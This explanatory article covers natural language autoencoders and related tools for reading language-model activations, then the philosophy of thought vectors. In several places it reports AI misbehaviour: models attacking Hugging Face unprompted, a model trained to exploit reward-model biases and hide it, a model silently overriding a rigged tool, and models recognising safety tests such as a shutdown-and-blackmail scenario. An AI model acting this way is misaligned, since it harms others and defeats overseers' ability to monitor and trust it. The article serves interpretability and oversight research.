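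Reasoning in vectors raises a concern about oversight because people can read written reasoning directly, but can read a vector only through an interpreter, such as a probe, a lens or a tool that turns activations into prose. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' written reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened. Written reasoning is an imperfect record, since a model can write one thing and compute another. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes it as a useful but possibly fragile opportunity for oversight. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) points out that Coconut's vectors have no inherent meaning as text, so an investigator would also have to show that the interpreter had read them correctly.

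## Translating activations into English

The J-lens turns a vector into a list of words, but the list doesn't show how the ideas are related. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that describes a vector in several English sentences (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They trained one language model to write the description and a second to rebuild the vector from it.

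The describing model has learned facts about the world and how texts usually continue, so a plausible sentence may come from its weights instead of the vector. The themes of the descriptions seem to come mostly from the vector, but many of the names, numbers and quotations do not. The descriptions also rarely state what caused the behaviour of the model that produced the vector.

### From a vector to words and back

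A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, which both start as copies of the model being studied, called the target model. The verbalizer receives one vector, h, from the target model's residual stream in place of a token's embedding. Prompted with a fixed instruction to write a description, it produces four or five short pieces of text, z. It never receives the text the target model was processing.

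The reconstructor reads only z. It has the target's layers up to the one that h came from, and a last step converts its vector at the final token into an estimate of h, which we can call R(z). Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by backpropagation. Errors can't pass back through a choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a small error and less likely if it led to a large one.

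Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average of all the vectors. Suppose the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from each of them is 0.5. If the NLA rebuilds them as (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), the squared error is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1 each time, so the FVE is 1 − 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.8. An NLA that always gave the average would score 0.

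The researchers trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, reading the stream two-thirds of the way through the layers. Plain copies of the target didn't work as starting points, because the verbalizer had never received a middle-layer vector as input and wrote nonsense. In some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE went up, because nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or true.

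They therefore began with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the vectors, and the reconstructor learned to rebuild the vectors from the summaries. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training to reduce the reconstruction error raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from its warm-start style.

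The warm start is one way the descriptions can end up with words that don't come from the vector. Claude saw only the text, so its summaries were guesses about what a model might represent.

### Editing a planned rhyme

Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic had found that Haiku 3.5 considers possible rhymes before it starts the line that will end with one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test on Opus 4.6 with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of that line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times and referred to lines of verse that were not in the prompt.

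To test whether the model used this information, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's own vector at the line break:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The constant α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The change worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

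This shows that a change at the line break can alter a rhyme several words later, and Lindsey's study provides independent evidence of planning. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so Δ might have made that word more likely whether or not the model had planned on "rabbit". A stricter version of the test replaced the whole vector with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5 when the replacement was made at the layer where Lindsey's study had located the plan.

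A second experiment avoided the problem of the added word. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the NLA's descriptions mentioned it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the difference at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't name an odd number, so the model must have connected the change to its choice of number.

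The share of even answers changed with small details such as the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, also offer a weaker reading of the result, in which the added vector may work like a new sentence in the prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the vector affects the choice, but it would not show that the model had held a belief about rewards, which is what the original paper suggests.

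### Checking against training data and other tools

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In the five such transcripts they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language the model would switch to long before it switched, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

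The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. A model trained on such data would learn to look for hints of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples. This is the strongest of the independent checks because the faulty data existed regardless of the NLA's descriptions.

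In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool's result. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature of a sparse autoencoder contributes to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the problem, and it outweighed the feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

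In both cases, the NLA supplied a hypothesis and a separate check confirmed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs this way, since neither check shows that every statement in the descriptions was true.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

Safety tests often place a model in an invented situation, and a model may behave better if it can tell that the situation is a test. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and in one transcript its written reasoning expressed no suspicion that the situation was a test. But one of the NLA's descriptions for that transcript read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

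To measure this across many tests, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if a grading model found signs of awareness in any of them. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the paper, reports that 16 percent of responses counted as aware on a test of destructive actions in coding. The rate was 26 percent for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and less than 1 percent for ordinary conversations with users. On 7 of the 16 tests in the study, the rate was above 5 percent although the model never expressed any suspicion in writing.

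Nobody can directly observe whether a model recognises a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when it should. They compared tests with ordinary use, and also rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to make them more realistic. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all eleven, although some differences were within the noise. They also computed a direction from the difference between a prompt that announced a test and one that didn't. Adding it to the model's activations raised measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.

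The last result is good evidence that the verbalizer responds to something in the vector, but it doesn't show that the direction is present when nobody adds it. Šekrst and Geld point out that all three checks would also succeed if the model represented only that a prompt looked artificial or was formatted like a benchmark, and not that the model was being tested.

The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, the model expressed suspicion in its own writing more often than the NLA detected it. A sample of fifty tokens out of several thousand will usually miss a short remark, and even the descriptions at tokens next to such a remark did not mention a test.

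### Knowledge in the verbalizer's own weights

The researchers also tested whether NLAs help uncover a hidden motive. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on invented documents about an Oxford study. The study supposedly listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model then learned to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

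An auditing program based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the program succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3 percent with other tools. Some of the NLA's descriptions linked a habit to known biases of reward models, and a few named the Oxford study.

The NLA's training text did not include the invented documents, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the model that had learned them. Part of the phrase about known biases may therefore have come from the verbalizer's own weights, triggered by a vector that contained much less. An auditor may not mind, because the verbalizer got that knowledge from the target model, but the result doesn't show that one vector contained the whole explanation. The explanations also varied by layer. Those from an NLA just before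 the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from an NLA two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual biases.

### True themes and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a judge model split the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions into separate claims about the text and check each one. The text supported about 64 percent of the claims about themes, but only 28 percent of those about named people and things and 24 percent of those about finer details. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, one description named a real chronicle that the passage never mentions. Such false statements, made without any sign of doubt, are called confabulations.

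True claims were more likely than false ones to reappear in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also tended to increase the rebuilding error more than deleting a false one. Even so, the share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training on that error.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three open models with the published method and found that unsupported claims and badly written sentences increased as reconstruction improved. In the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic had released, between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the descriptions had no support in the input text. In one example, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description instead gives the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

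Their count includes any claim that the text neither states nor implies, so even a correct guess about the writer could count against the NLA.

The same descriptions were still informative. A judge model that saw only the description picked the text's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. Training also made the descriptions better at distinguishing similar texts that lead to different answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book".

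The clearest evidence that useful information comes from the vectors is in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026). Mossing also co-wrote the original NLA paper. They asked the language model Qwen3-8B to guess the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's writer. For nearly all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen answered more accurately from the NLA's descriptions of Qwen's own vectors than from the text. The verbalizer had no access to the text, so the information must have passed through the vectors. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text did contain the information for a model able to extract it.

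### Rebuilding vectors from false statements

A false description can still identify a vector. If a verbalizer writes "a text about cats" whenever the text is about dogs, and vice versa, the reconstructor can learn the swap and rebuild every vector correctly.

Lek and colleagues cite a study that came close to this by changing the warm start, training an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately false summaries written by Claude. After the main training, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with a normal warm start, but a judge model rated 99.3 percent of its statements implausible. The normal NLA was not very accurate either. The plausible share of its statements fell from 21 percent after the warm start to 7.6 percent at the end of training.

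One reason may be that Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, even in its false summaries. An NLA warm-started on only the part of each summary about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67, so the rest of each summary added little.

In a variation of that study, each of Claude's summaries included an added sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Training removed the sentence within 100 steps. It was the same for every vector, so it carried no information about any of them and wasted space in a short description. Training can leave in place a false statement that varies with the vector, because such a statement can still help the reconstructor.

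Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims in one of the released NLAs, again for a Qwen2.5-7B model. For each of 1,517 specific claims, Dingeto changed the claim to a false or different alternative, left the rest of the description alone and measured

dependence on the claim = score of original description − score of changed description

The score is 0 for a reconstruction no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The original descriptions averaged 0.84, and only about 2 percent of the changes to them lowered the score by more than 0.05. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected its score, but hiding its content words lowered the score sharply. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the general subject of the text and hardly at all on individual facts.

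The 2 percent is a minimum, because in a control the method detected a topic that Dingeto knew to be in the vector only 28 percent of the time. But linear probes on the same vectors were also about three times less accurate for specific facts than for the general subject. This suggests that the vectors lacked most of the details and the verbalizer made them up, although a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

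The released NLAs are for much smaller models than Opus 4.6, whose NLA gave more accurate descriptions. NLAs for larger models may therefore give better descriptions, but a higher FVE doesn't guarantee them. Of the three Claude NLAs, which had different training budgets, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE but did best on four of Anthropic's five tests of how informative the descriptions were.

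Šekrst and Geld extend the objection to claims about what the model is doing. A description might link a vector to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and include the claim that the model has decided to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to identify the vector, in which case replacing the claim about softening bad news with a false account of the vector's purpose would lower the score only slightly. Anthropic's deletion experiment doesn't rule this out, because it tested only claims about the text.

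Steering experiments can test such claims, as the rhyme and reward experiments did. Šekrst and Geld reply that these tests work best when researchers already know the answer, which is when they need the tests least. For a hidden goal in a real model, there may be no known answer to compare the description with.

### Private codes

Swapping cats and dogs would be a code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. If the information had been hidden in particular word choices or in the order of the parts, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction. The changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

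The tests could miss a code based on false meanings, though. If "cat" stands for dogs, its French translation "chat" does too. Dingeto found such codes in small models trained on made-up stories and market scenes, where the true content of every vector was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's descriptions, this dependence mostly disappeared, but the dependence on true statements remained.

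These toy descriptions filled in a fixed template with words from a small vocabulary, and nobody has shown that the Claude NLAs use a similar code. Testing the NLAs' descriptions with an independent reconstructor would be a better way to look for such a code than translating them into French.

### Rewarding accuracy

A direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude read each text along with some possible continuations and score the accuracy of the NLA's descriptions. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, mainly because they became vague. For a notice about an event in Cornell's Korean language programme, the standard NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola. The NLA trained with the accuracy reward wrote "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

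Adding the reward for only the last 50 steps, after 500 steps of ordinary training, worked better. Accuracy rose substantially and the descriptions became only slightly vaguer, though the NLA also became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had inserted into the vectors. However, Claude could check only claims about the text and its continuations. Claims about the model's internal state earned no reward or penalty, so the method improves the claims that a reader could already check.

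More training doesn't reliably help either. Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how Qwen had solved mathematics problems and when a book was written.

Lek and colleagues changed the rebuilding task instead. They noticed that the usual loss can give no credit for useful information. Suppose that four vectors are equally likely:

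(1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1)

Without a description, a reconstructor that guesses (1, 0) makes squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, an average of 2. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, leaving only the first two vectors. The guess (1, 0) then has errors of 0 and 4, so the average is still 2, and no other guess of length 1 has a lower average.

Their method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the vector with random noise added, which the reconstructor has to remove. If the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.5), it is equally close to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the description "horizontal" shows which is right. The description now reduces the error and earns a reward. The table gives percentages for the two methods on questions about properties of the text, such as its topic and tense, which a judge model answered from the description alone.

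| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Questions answered correctly, standard NLA | Questions answered correctly, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

The descriptions stayed about as informative and contained fewer unsupported claims, but most claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA doesn't check whether a claim is true, so it can also reward false ones.

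Dingeto proposes changing how the target model is trained. During training, small linear probes have to predict chosen facts from the model's vectors, which pushes the model to store those facts in a form that is easy to read. On the small language model Pythia-160M, a new verbalizer then named words from the text correctly 44 to 46 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent without this training. A separate probe was also good at distinguishing the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and it can't be added to a finished model without further training. Changing these vectors also barely affected the model's behaviour, so the model may store the facts without using them.

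### Whether a description reveals a cause

People who investigate a model usually want to know why it gave an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood tested whether an NLA's descriptions help with this. Sood asked two models survey questions with and without pressure towards one of the answers. In one version, the prompt claimed that most people had chosen option C. Sood then trained a simple classifier to recover three things from the words of the descriptions. The scores are on the ranking measure where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

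| What the classifier had to recover | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer the model gave | 0.98 or higher |
| The answer the pressure favoured | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.58 to 0.60 |

The third score was no better than a classifier could get from the model's answer alone. The score was higher on another set of questions, at 0.83 to 0.92, but that set had only 32 distinct claims, and Sood thinks it was easier for the classifier.

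The vectors contained more than the descriptions did. When the prompt claimed that most people had chosen an option, a linear probe on Qwen's vectors scored 0.86 on the third question, while the descriptions scored 0.58. The probe had the advantage of being trained for this one question. When the pressure came from a person's stated preference instead, the probe led by less than 0.1.

Sood also added a sentence to each description stating whether the pressure had changed the model's answer. True sentences helped the reconstructor no more than false ones did, which suggests that training never rewarded the verbalizer for including this information.

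Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in a larger test, reported in *Would this change your answer?* They collected puzzling behaviours from ordinary conversations and ran experiments to find which changes to the prompt would prevent them. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, evidently because the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

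Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter the behaviour. It predicted no better with an NLA than with the transcript alone, and sparse autoencoders didn't help either. The descriptions usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the changes that had an effect. Three of the authors also worked on the original NLA paper.

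Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the NLA's descriptions showed if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor any of their improvements helped. They suggest this may be because activations contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Sood's probe is evidence against this explanation, at least for one kind of pressure.

### Activation oracles

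An NLA describes a vector without being given a particular question about it, whereas an activation oracle, a method that Karvonen and others introduced earlier, answers a specific question, such as which language a text is in. Researchers train the oracle on questions with known answers. For example, they might instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations, and train the oracle to answer questions about the conversation from those activations. A user can ask an oracle the question they care about, but its training covers only questions whose answers researchers already know.

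An oracle can also answer from the question alone, for example by replying "yes" when someone asks whether the model represents a user as Russian. An unprompted mention of Russian from an NLA is stronger evidence. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles, simple rewordings of a question changed the scores by as much as 10 percent. One oracle, when asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

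Other tests of oracles had mixed results. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle predicting whether a model was about to answer A or B scored 0.55, barely better than guessing. When asked for the answers to arithmetic problems before the model had written those answers, it gave numbers unrelated to the problems. In experiments by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, oracles also did not help predict the effects of changing a prompt.

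Some of an oracle's answers seem to come from the activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* compares an oracle with an ordinary language model that received the same tokens as text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the oracle scored 0.45 at naming the previous token in a chain of thought, and the language model scored 0.20. But when the researchers gave the oracle no activations, it answered questions more readily than it had with them.

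## Whether a vector can be a thought

A natural language autoencoder describes a vector in sentences. Hinton holds that the vector itself is the thought and that a sentence only reports it. His opponents reply that a thought has parts in particular roles, which a list of numbers need not have. A vector can represent parts in roles, and some trained networks produce vectors that do. But a thought also involves an attitude, such as believing or wanting, and current tools for reading vectors are much worse at detecting attitudes.

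### Hinton's case against inner sentences

For about fifty years, most AI researchers stored knowledge as formulas such as bites(dog, man) and wrote programs that used rules to derive new ones. In this approach, understanding a sentence means translating it into a formula. The symbols "dog" and "man" have no inner structure, so a program can only check whether two symbols are the same.

In 2015, Hinton and two co-authors argued that the new translation networks cast serious doubt on this view. The networks translated English into French through a vector, without being given formulas or rules of inference. The three researchers thought it more likely that everyday reasoning consists of many analogies made at once.

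Bengio, LeCun and Hinton explained why vectors suit analogies in their Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI* (2021). If "Tuesday" and "Thursday" have similar vectors, they have similar effects on the rest of the network. For example, if the vectors are (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.3), a neuron with weights (2, 1) computes 2.0 for Tuesday and 1.9 for Thursday, so most of what it has learned about one day applies to the other. To make the same connection, a program that works with symbols needs a rule stating that both are weekdays.

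In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Hinton described how he thinks understanding works. Each word starts with a large set of active features, some of them uncertain, since a word like "May" could be a verb, a month or a woman's name. The features of neighbouring words then adjust to one another until they fit together. This can even give an invented word a meaning. Most people who hear "She scrummed him with the frying pan" guess that she hit him.

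If thoughts are vectors, we need to explain why people describe them in words. In an interview for On the Media, *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton says that people cannot show one another their brain states, so they exchange words that act as "pointers" to them. He was arguing against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who holds that thought is close to language.

The GV interview explains how a word can refer to a vector. Someone who reports seeing pink elephants is describing a situation in the world that would normally cause their brain state, rather than anything pink in the brain. Someone who says they feel angry is describing what their state would normally cause, such as hitting somebody. A thought can be described either way, by the words that would have caused it or by the words it would lead the thinker to produce. Among the tools for reading networks, probes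 likewise work from the input and the J-lens from the output.

The argument from translation shows only that engineers don't have to build formulas into a translation system. Training could still have produced something like a formula if the encoder learned to store "dog" as the biter and "man" as the bitten in some pattern across its numbers.

Words also seem to help produce thoughts as well as report them, at least in language models. When Zhang and colleagues swapped written reasoning steps between questions, the models became much less accurate, so they were relying on what they had written. Hinton's account fits quick, intuitive judgments best. In 2021, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton described deep learning's work on deliberate, step-by-step tasks as "still in its infancy". They wanted networks that could handle abstract variables and recombine pieces of knowledge, as symbolic programs do,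 while still computing with vectors. Language models have since become much better at such tasks, largely by writing out their steps.

### Who bites whom

The best-known objection to Hinton's view is older than the term "thought vector". In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think "the dog bites the man" can also think "the man bites the dog", and vice versa. They called this property systematicity.

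They explained systematicity by proposing that thoughts are structured like sentences. The thought that the dog bites the man has the parts "dog", "man" and "bites", and two roles, the biter and the bitten. A mind that can put the dog or the man in either role can also think that the man bites the dog. They argued that a neural network might have a vector for one thought and none for the other, so even if a particular network were systematic, the fact that it is a network wouldn't explain why.

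Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could have such thoughts. As *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) notes, they accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, but did not explain how to tell whether one had. They would say that the symbols explain such a network's thinking, and that the network is only the machinery the symbols run on.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related objection with an experiment. He trained a network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even numbers, which end in 0. A person who sees a few examples usually guesses the rule and copies an odd number correctly, but the network changed the final 1 to 0. The output neuron for the last digit had only been trained to give 0, and nothing the network learned from the other digits carried over to that neuron. A rule such as "output = input" has a variable that stands for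 any digit in any place, and Marcus argued that standard networks lack such variables.

In 2014, the computer scientist Raymond Mooney put the objection more bluntly, complaining with two expletives that you can't cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector. *What you can cram into a single vector*, a study of probes by Conneau and colleagues, takes its title from this remark.

A small example shows what worries these critics. Let the vector for "dog" be (1, 0) and the vector for "man" be (0, 1). The simplest way to combine them is to add them:

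the dog bites the man: (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1)

the man bites the dog: (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1)

The two thoughts have the same vector. Adding a vector for "bites" changes both sums by the same amount, so they stay equal. Longer vectors for the words don't help either, because the order in which vectors are added doesn't affect their sum.

### Multiplying words by roles

Paul Smolensky, another cognitive scientist, worked out an answer around 1990. His method multiplies each word's vector by a vector for its role, then adds the results. The biter's role could be (1, 0) and the bitten's (0, 1). Multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a table, called a tensor product, with a row for each number in the word's vector and a column for each number in the role's.

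For "the dog bites the man", the products are

dog × biter = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

man × bitten = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

and their sum is [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. For "the man bites the dog", they are

man × biter = [[0, 0], [1, 0]]

dog × bitten = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]

and their sum is [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. The two thoughts now have different tables. Written out as lists, the tables are (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), so each thought still fits into one vector.

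A later component can also recover the biter by multiplying the table by the biter's role, (1, 0), which picks out the first column. The first table gives (1, 0), the vector for "dog", and the second gives (0, 1), the vector for "man". The same operation works for any word in the role. A network built this way can represent both sentences once it has the words and the roles, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for.

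The drawback of tables is their size. If each word vector has 1,000 numbers and each role vector has 10, a table has 10,000 numbers. A clause inside another clause needs its own role, so its table is multiplied by a role vector again, which gives 100,000 numbers. Each further level of nesting makes the table ten times larger.

Hinton prefers another way of handling nested clauses, which he was working on in 1973. His example in the GV interview is "John dislikes Bill, because he was rude to Mary". He wants the network to use the same neurons for the clause about rudeness as for the whole sentence, so it has to store the main clause somewhere else in the meantime. He proposes "fast weights", temporary changes to connection strengths from which the network can later rebuild the earlier activations. On this proposal, a complicated thought is never all present in one activation vector, because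 part of it is stored in the connections.

In a 1990 reply to Smolensky's answer, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that a written sentence contains the word "dog", whereas a table of numbers only lets someone work out that "dog" was used to make it. If we rotate the vectors, "dog" may be spread over every entry in the table. They doubted that a part that isn't physically there could cause anything. But a component that multiplies the table by the vector for the biter's role will respond differently to the two sentences because a different word was in that role, and this seems to be enough for the word to count as a cause.

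They also objected that a network can use tensor products but nothing forces it to. This objection is more serious, because nobody designs the vectors inside a trained network. We need experiments to find out whether training produces anything like Smolensky's tables.

### Roles in trained networks

Tom McCoy, Smolensky and others tested this on recurrent networks in 2019. They approximated a trained encoder's vectors with sums of tensor products, learning the word and role vectors that gave the closest match. They then gave these approximations to the original decoder. If the decoder still produced the right output, the approximations had captured what it used.

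This worked very well for networks trained to reproduce short sequences of digits. The roles were positions in the sequence, such as "third from the left". Nobody had built roles into these networks, so they had learned something close to Smolensky's scheme through training alone.

The results were less favourable for four encoders trained on ordinary sentences, including skip-thought. An imitation that ignored roles and just added up the words matched their vectors fairly well, and adding roles improved the match only slightly. This fits the skip-thought model's mistake about the performer and the motorcycle. Reproducing a sequence requires keeping its order, but predicting a neighbouring sentence rarely depends on who did what to whom.

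Researchers have since found a different kind of binding in language models. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes work by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt on how a model keeps track of which things go together. If a text states that Greg lives in Italy and Carol lives in France, the model gives the vectors for "Greg" and "Italy" matching values in a small part of the space, called the binding subspace. It gives the vectors for "Carol" and "France" different matching values there.

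Feng and colleagues used this to read whole statements from a model's activations. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third compares their marks to decide which name belongs with which country. Together they produce a list of statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The probes can combine any name and country they recognise, so they don't need separate training for every possible statement. Researchers still have to choose the kinds of statement beforehand.

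This scheme answers Fodor and Pylyshyn, but it doesn't quite answer Mooney. If we write the marks as m₁ and m₂, the four vectors are roughly

Greg + m₁, Italy + m₁, Carol + m₂, France + m₂

Adding all four vectors gives Greg + Italy + Carol + France + 2m₁ + 2m₂. The total is the same if Greg lives in France and Carol in Italy, so the marks work only because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. In this case, two vectors and the relation between them hold the statement about Greg, and neither vector contains the whole thought.

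A network with structured vectors may not use them as symbols. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* turned Fodor's requirements for concepts into a set of tests. The networks it examined passed several but failed the causal tests, which check whether the representations drive behaviour in the right way.

### What makes a vector a representation

The dispute so far has taken for granted that a vector can be about dogs in the first place. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for this. For a vector to represent a property of the input, such as whether the subject is plural,

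- the vector must carry information about the property;
- the network must use that information for its task;
- it must be possible for the vector to misrepresent the property.

Probes can test the first condition and interventions the second.

These conditions draw on a long argument in philosophy. According to Chalmers, most theories of what gives a mental state its content rely on information (what causes the state), on use (what the state causes), or on both. These correspond closely to Hinton's two ways of describing a thought. Neither seems to be enough alone. Information works well for perception, since a neuron that detects edges becomes active when there are edges, but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy. Use works better for abstract ideas, but often doesn't determine which of several possible contents a state has.

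The third condition comes from a problem Fodor raised. Suppose a neuron becomes active for dogs, and also for foxes seen at dusk. If it represents whatever makes it active, it represents "dog or fox at dusk" and is never wrong. To count the fox as a mistake, we need some reason why the neuron is about dogs only. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that the dog is only one of many causes of the activation, along with the light reflected from the dog and the image on the retina. A theory has to explain why the neuron represents the dog and not one of those.

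Teleosemantics is a family of theories in which a state's history determines what it represents. A state represents dogs, for example, if evolution or learning shaped it to respond to dogs. The standard objection is the Swampman, an imaginary being formed by chance as an exact physical copy of a person. It would behave just as the person does, but on these theories its states would represent nothing because it has no history. The philosopher Nicholas Shea partly accepts this conclusion, agreeing that a new Swampman's states would not immediately have settled content.

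A trained network has a history that the Swampman lacks, and Chalmers allows that training conditions could play the role of evolution in determining what its states represent. If the training pictures of foxes were labelled "not dog", the dog neuron's response to a fox at dusk is an error. A language model's training has no such labels for most of what its vectors seem to represent, so its history does less to determine their content.

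Hinton's example of a machine having an experience includes a misrepresentation. In the One Decision interview, he imagines a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm. Someone secretly puts a prism in front of the camera, and the chatbot points to one side of an object that is straight ahead. When it learns about the prism, it says it had the subjective experience of the object being off to one side. Hinton thinks it would be using "subjective experience" just as people do, to describe how the world would have to be for its perception to be correct. Whether or not the chatbot would feel anything, its internal state would represent the object's position incorrectly.

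Not everyone accepts the third condition. Chalmers sees the possibility of error as a test for theories of content that doesn't help to determine what a given state represents. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a mostly inaccurate representation can still lead to reliable success within a particular task. The paper also objects that Harding ties representation to one task. A vector might then represent whether the subject is singular or plural when the network completes sentences but not when it translates them, even if the same activations play a similar role in both. Restricting representation to one task makes the conditions easier to test but less able to explain how a model behaves in general.

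### Content and attitude

A vector that met all three conditions would represent something, but it might still not be a thought. Chalmers divides a thought into a content and an attitude towards it. The content is a proposition, something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside". A person can believe that it is hot outside, want it to be, suppose it for the sake of argument, or give it a probability of one half. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes.

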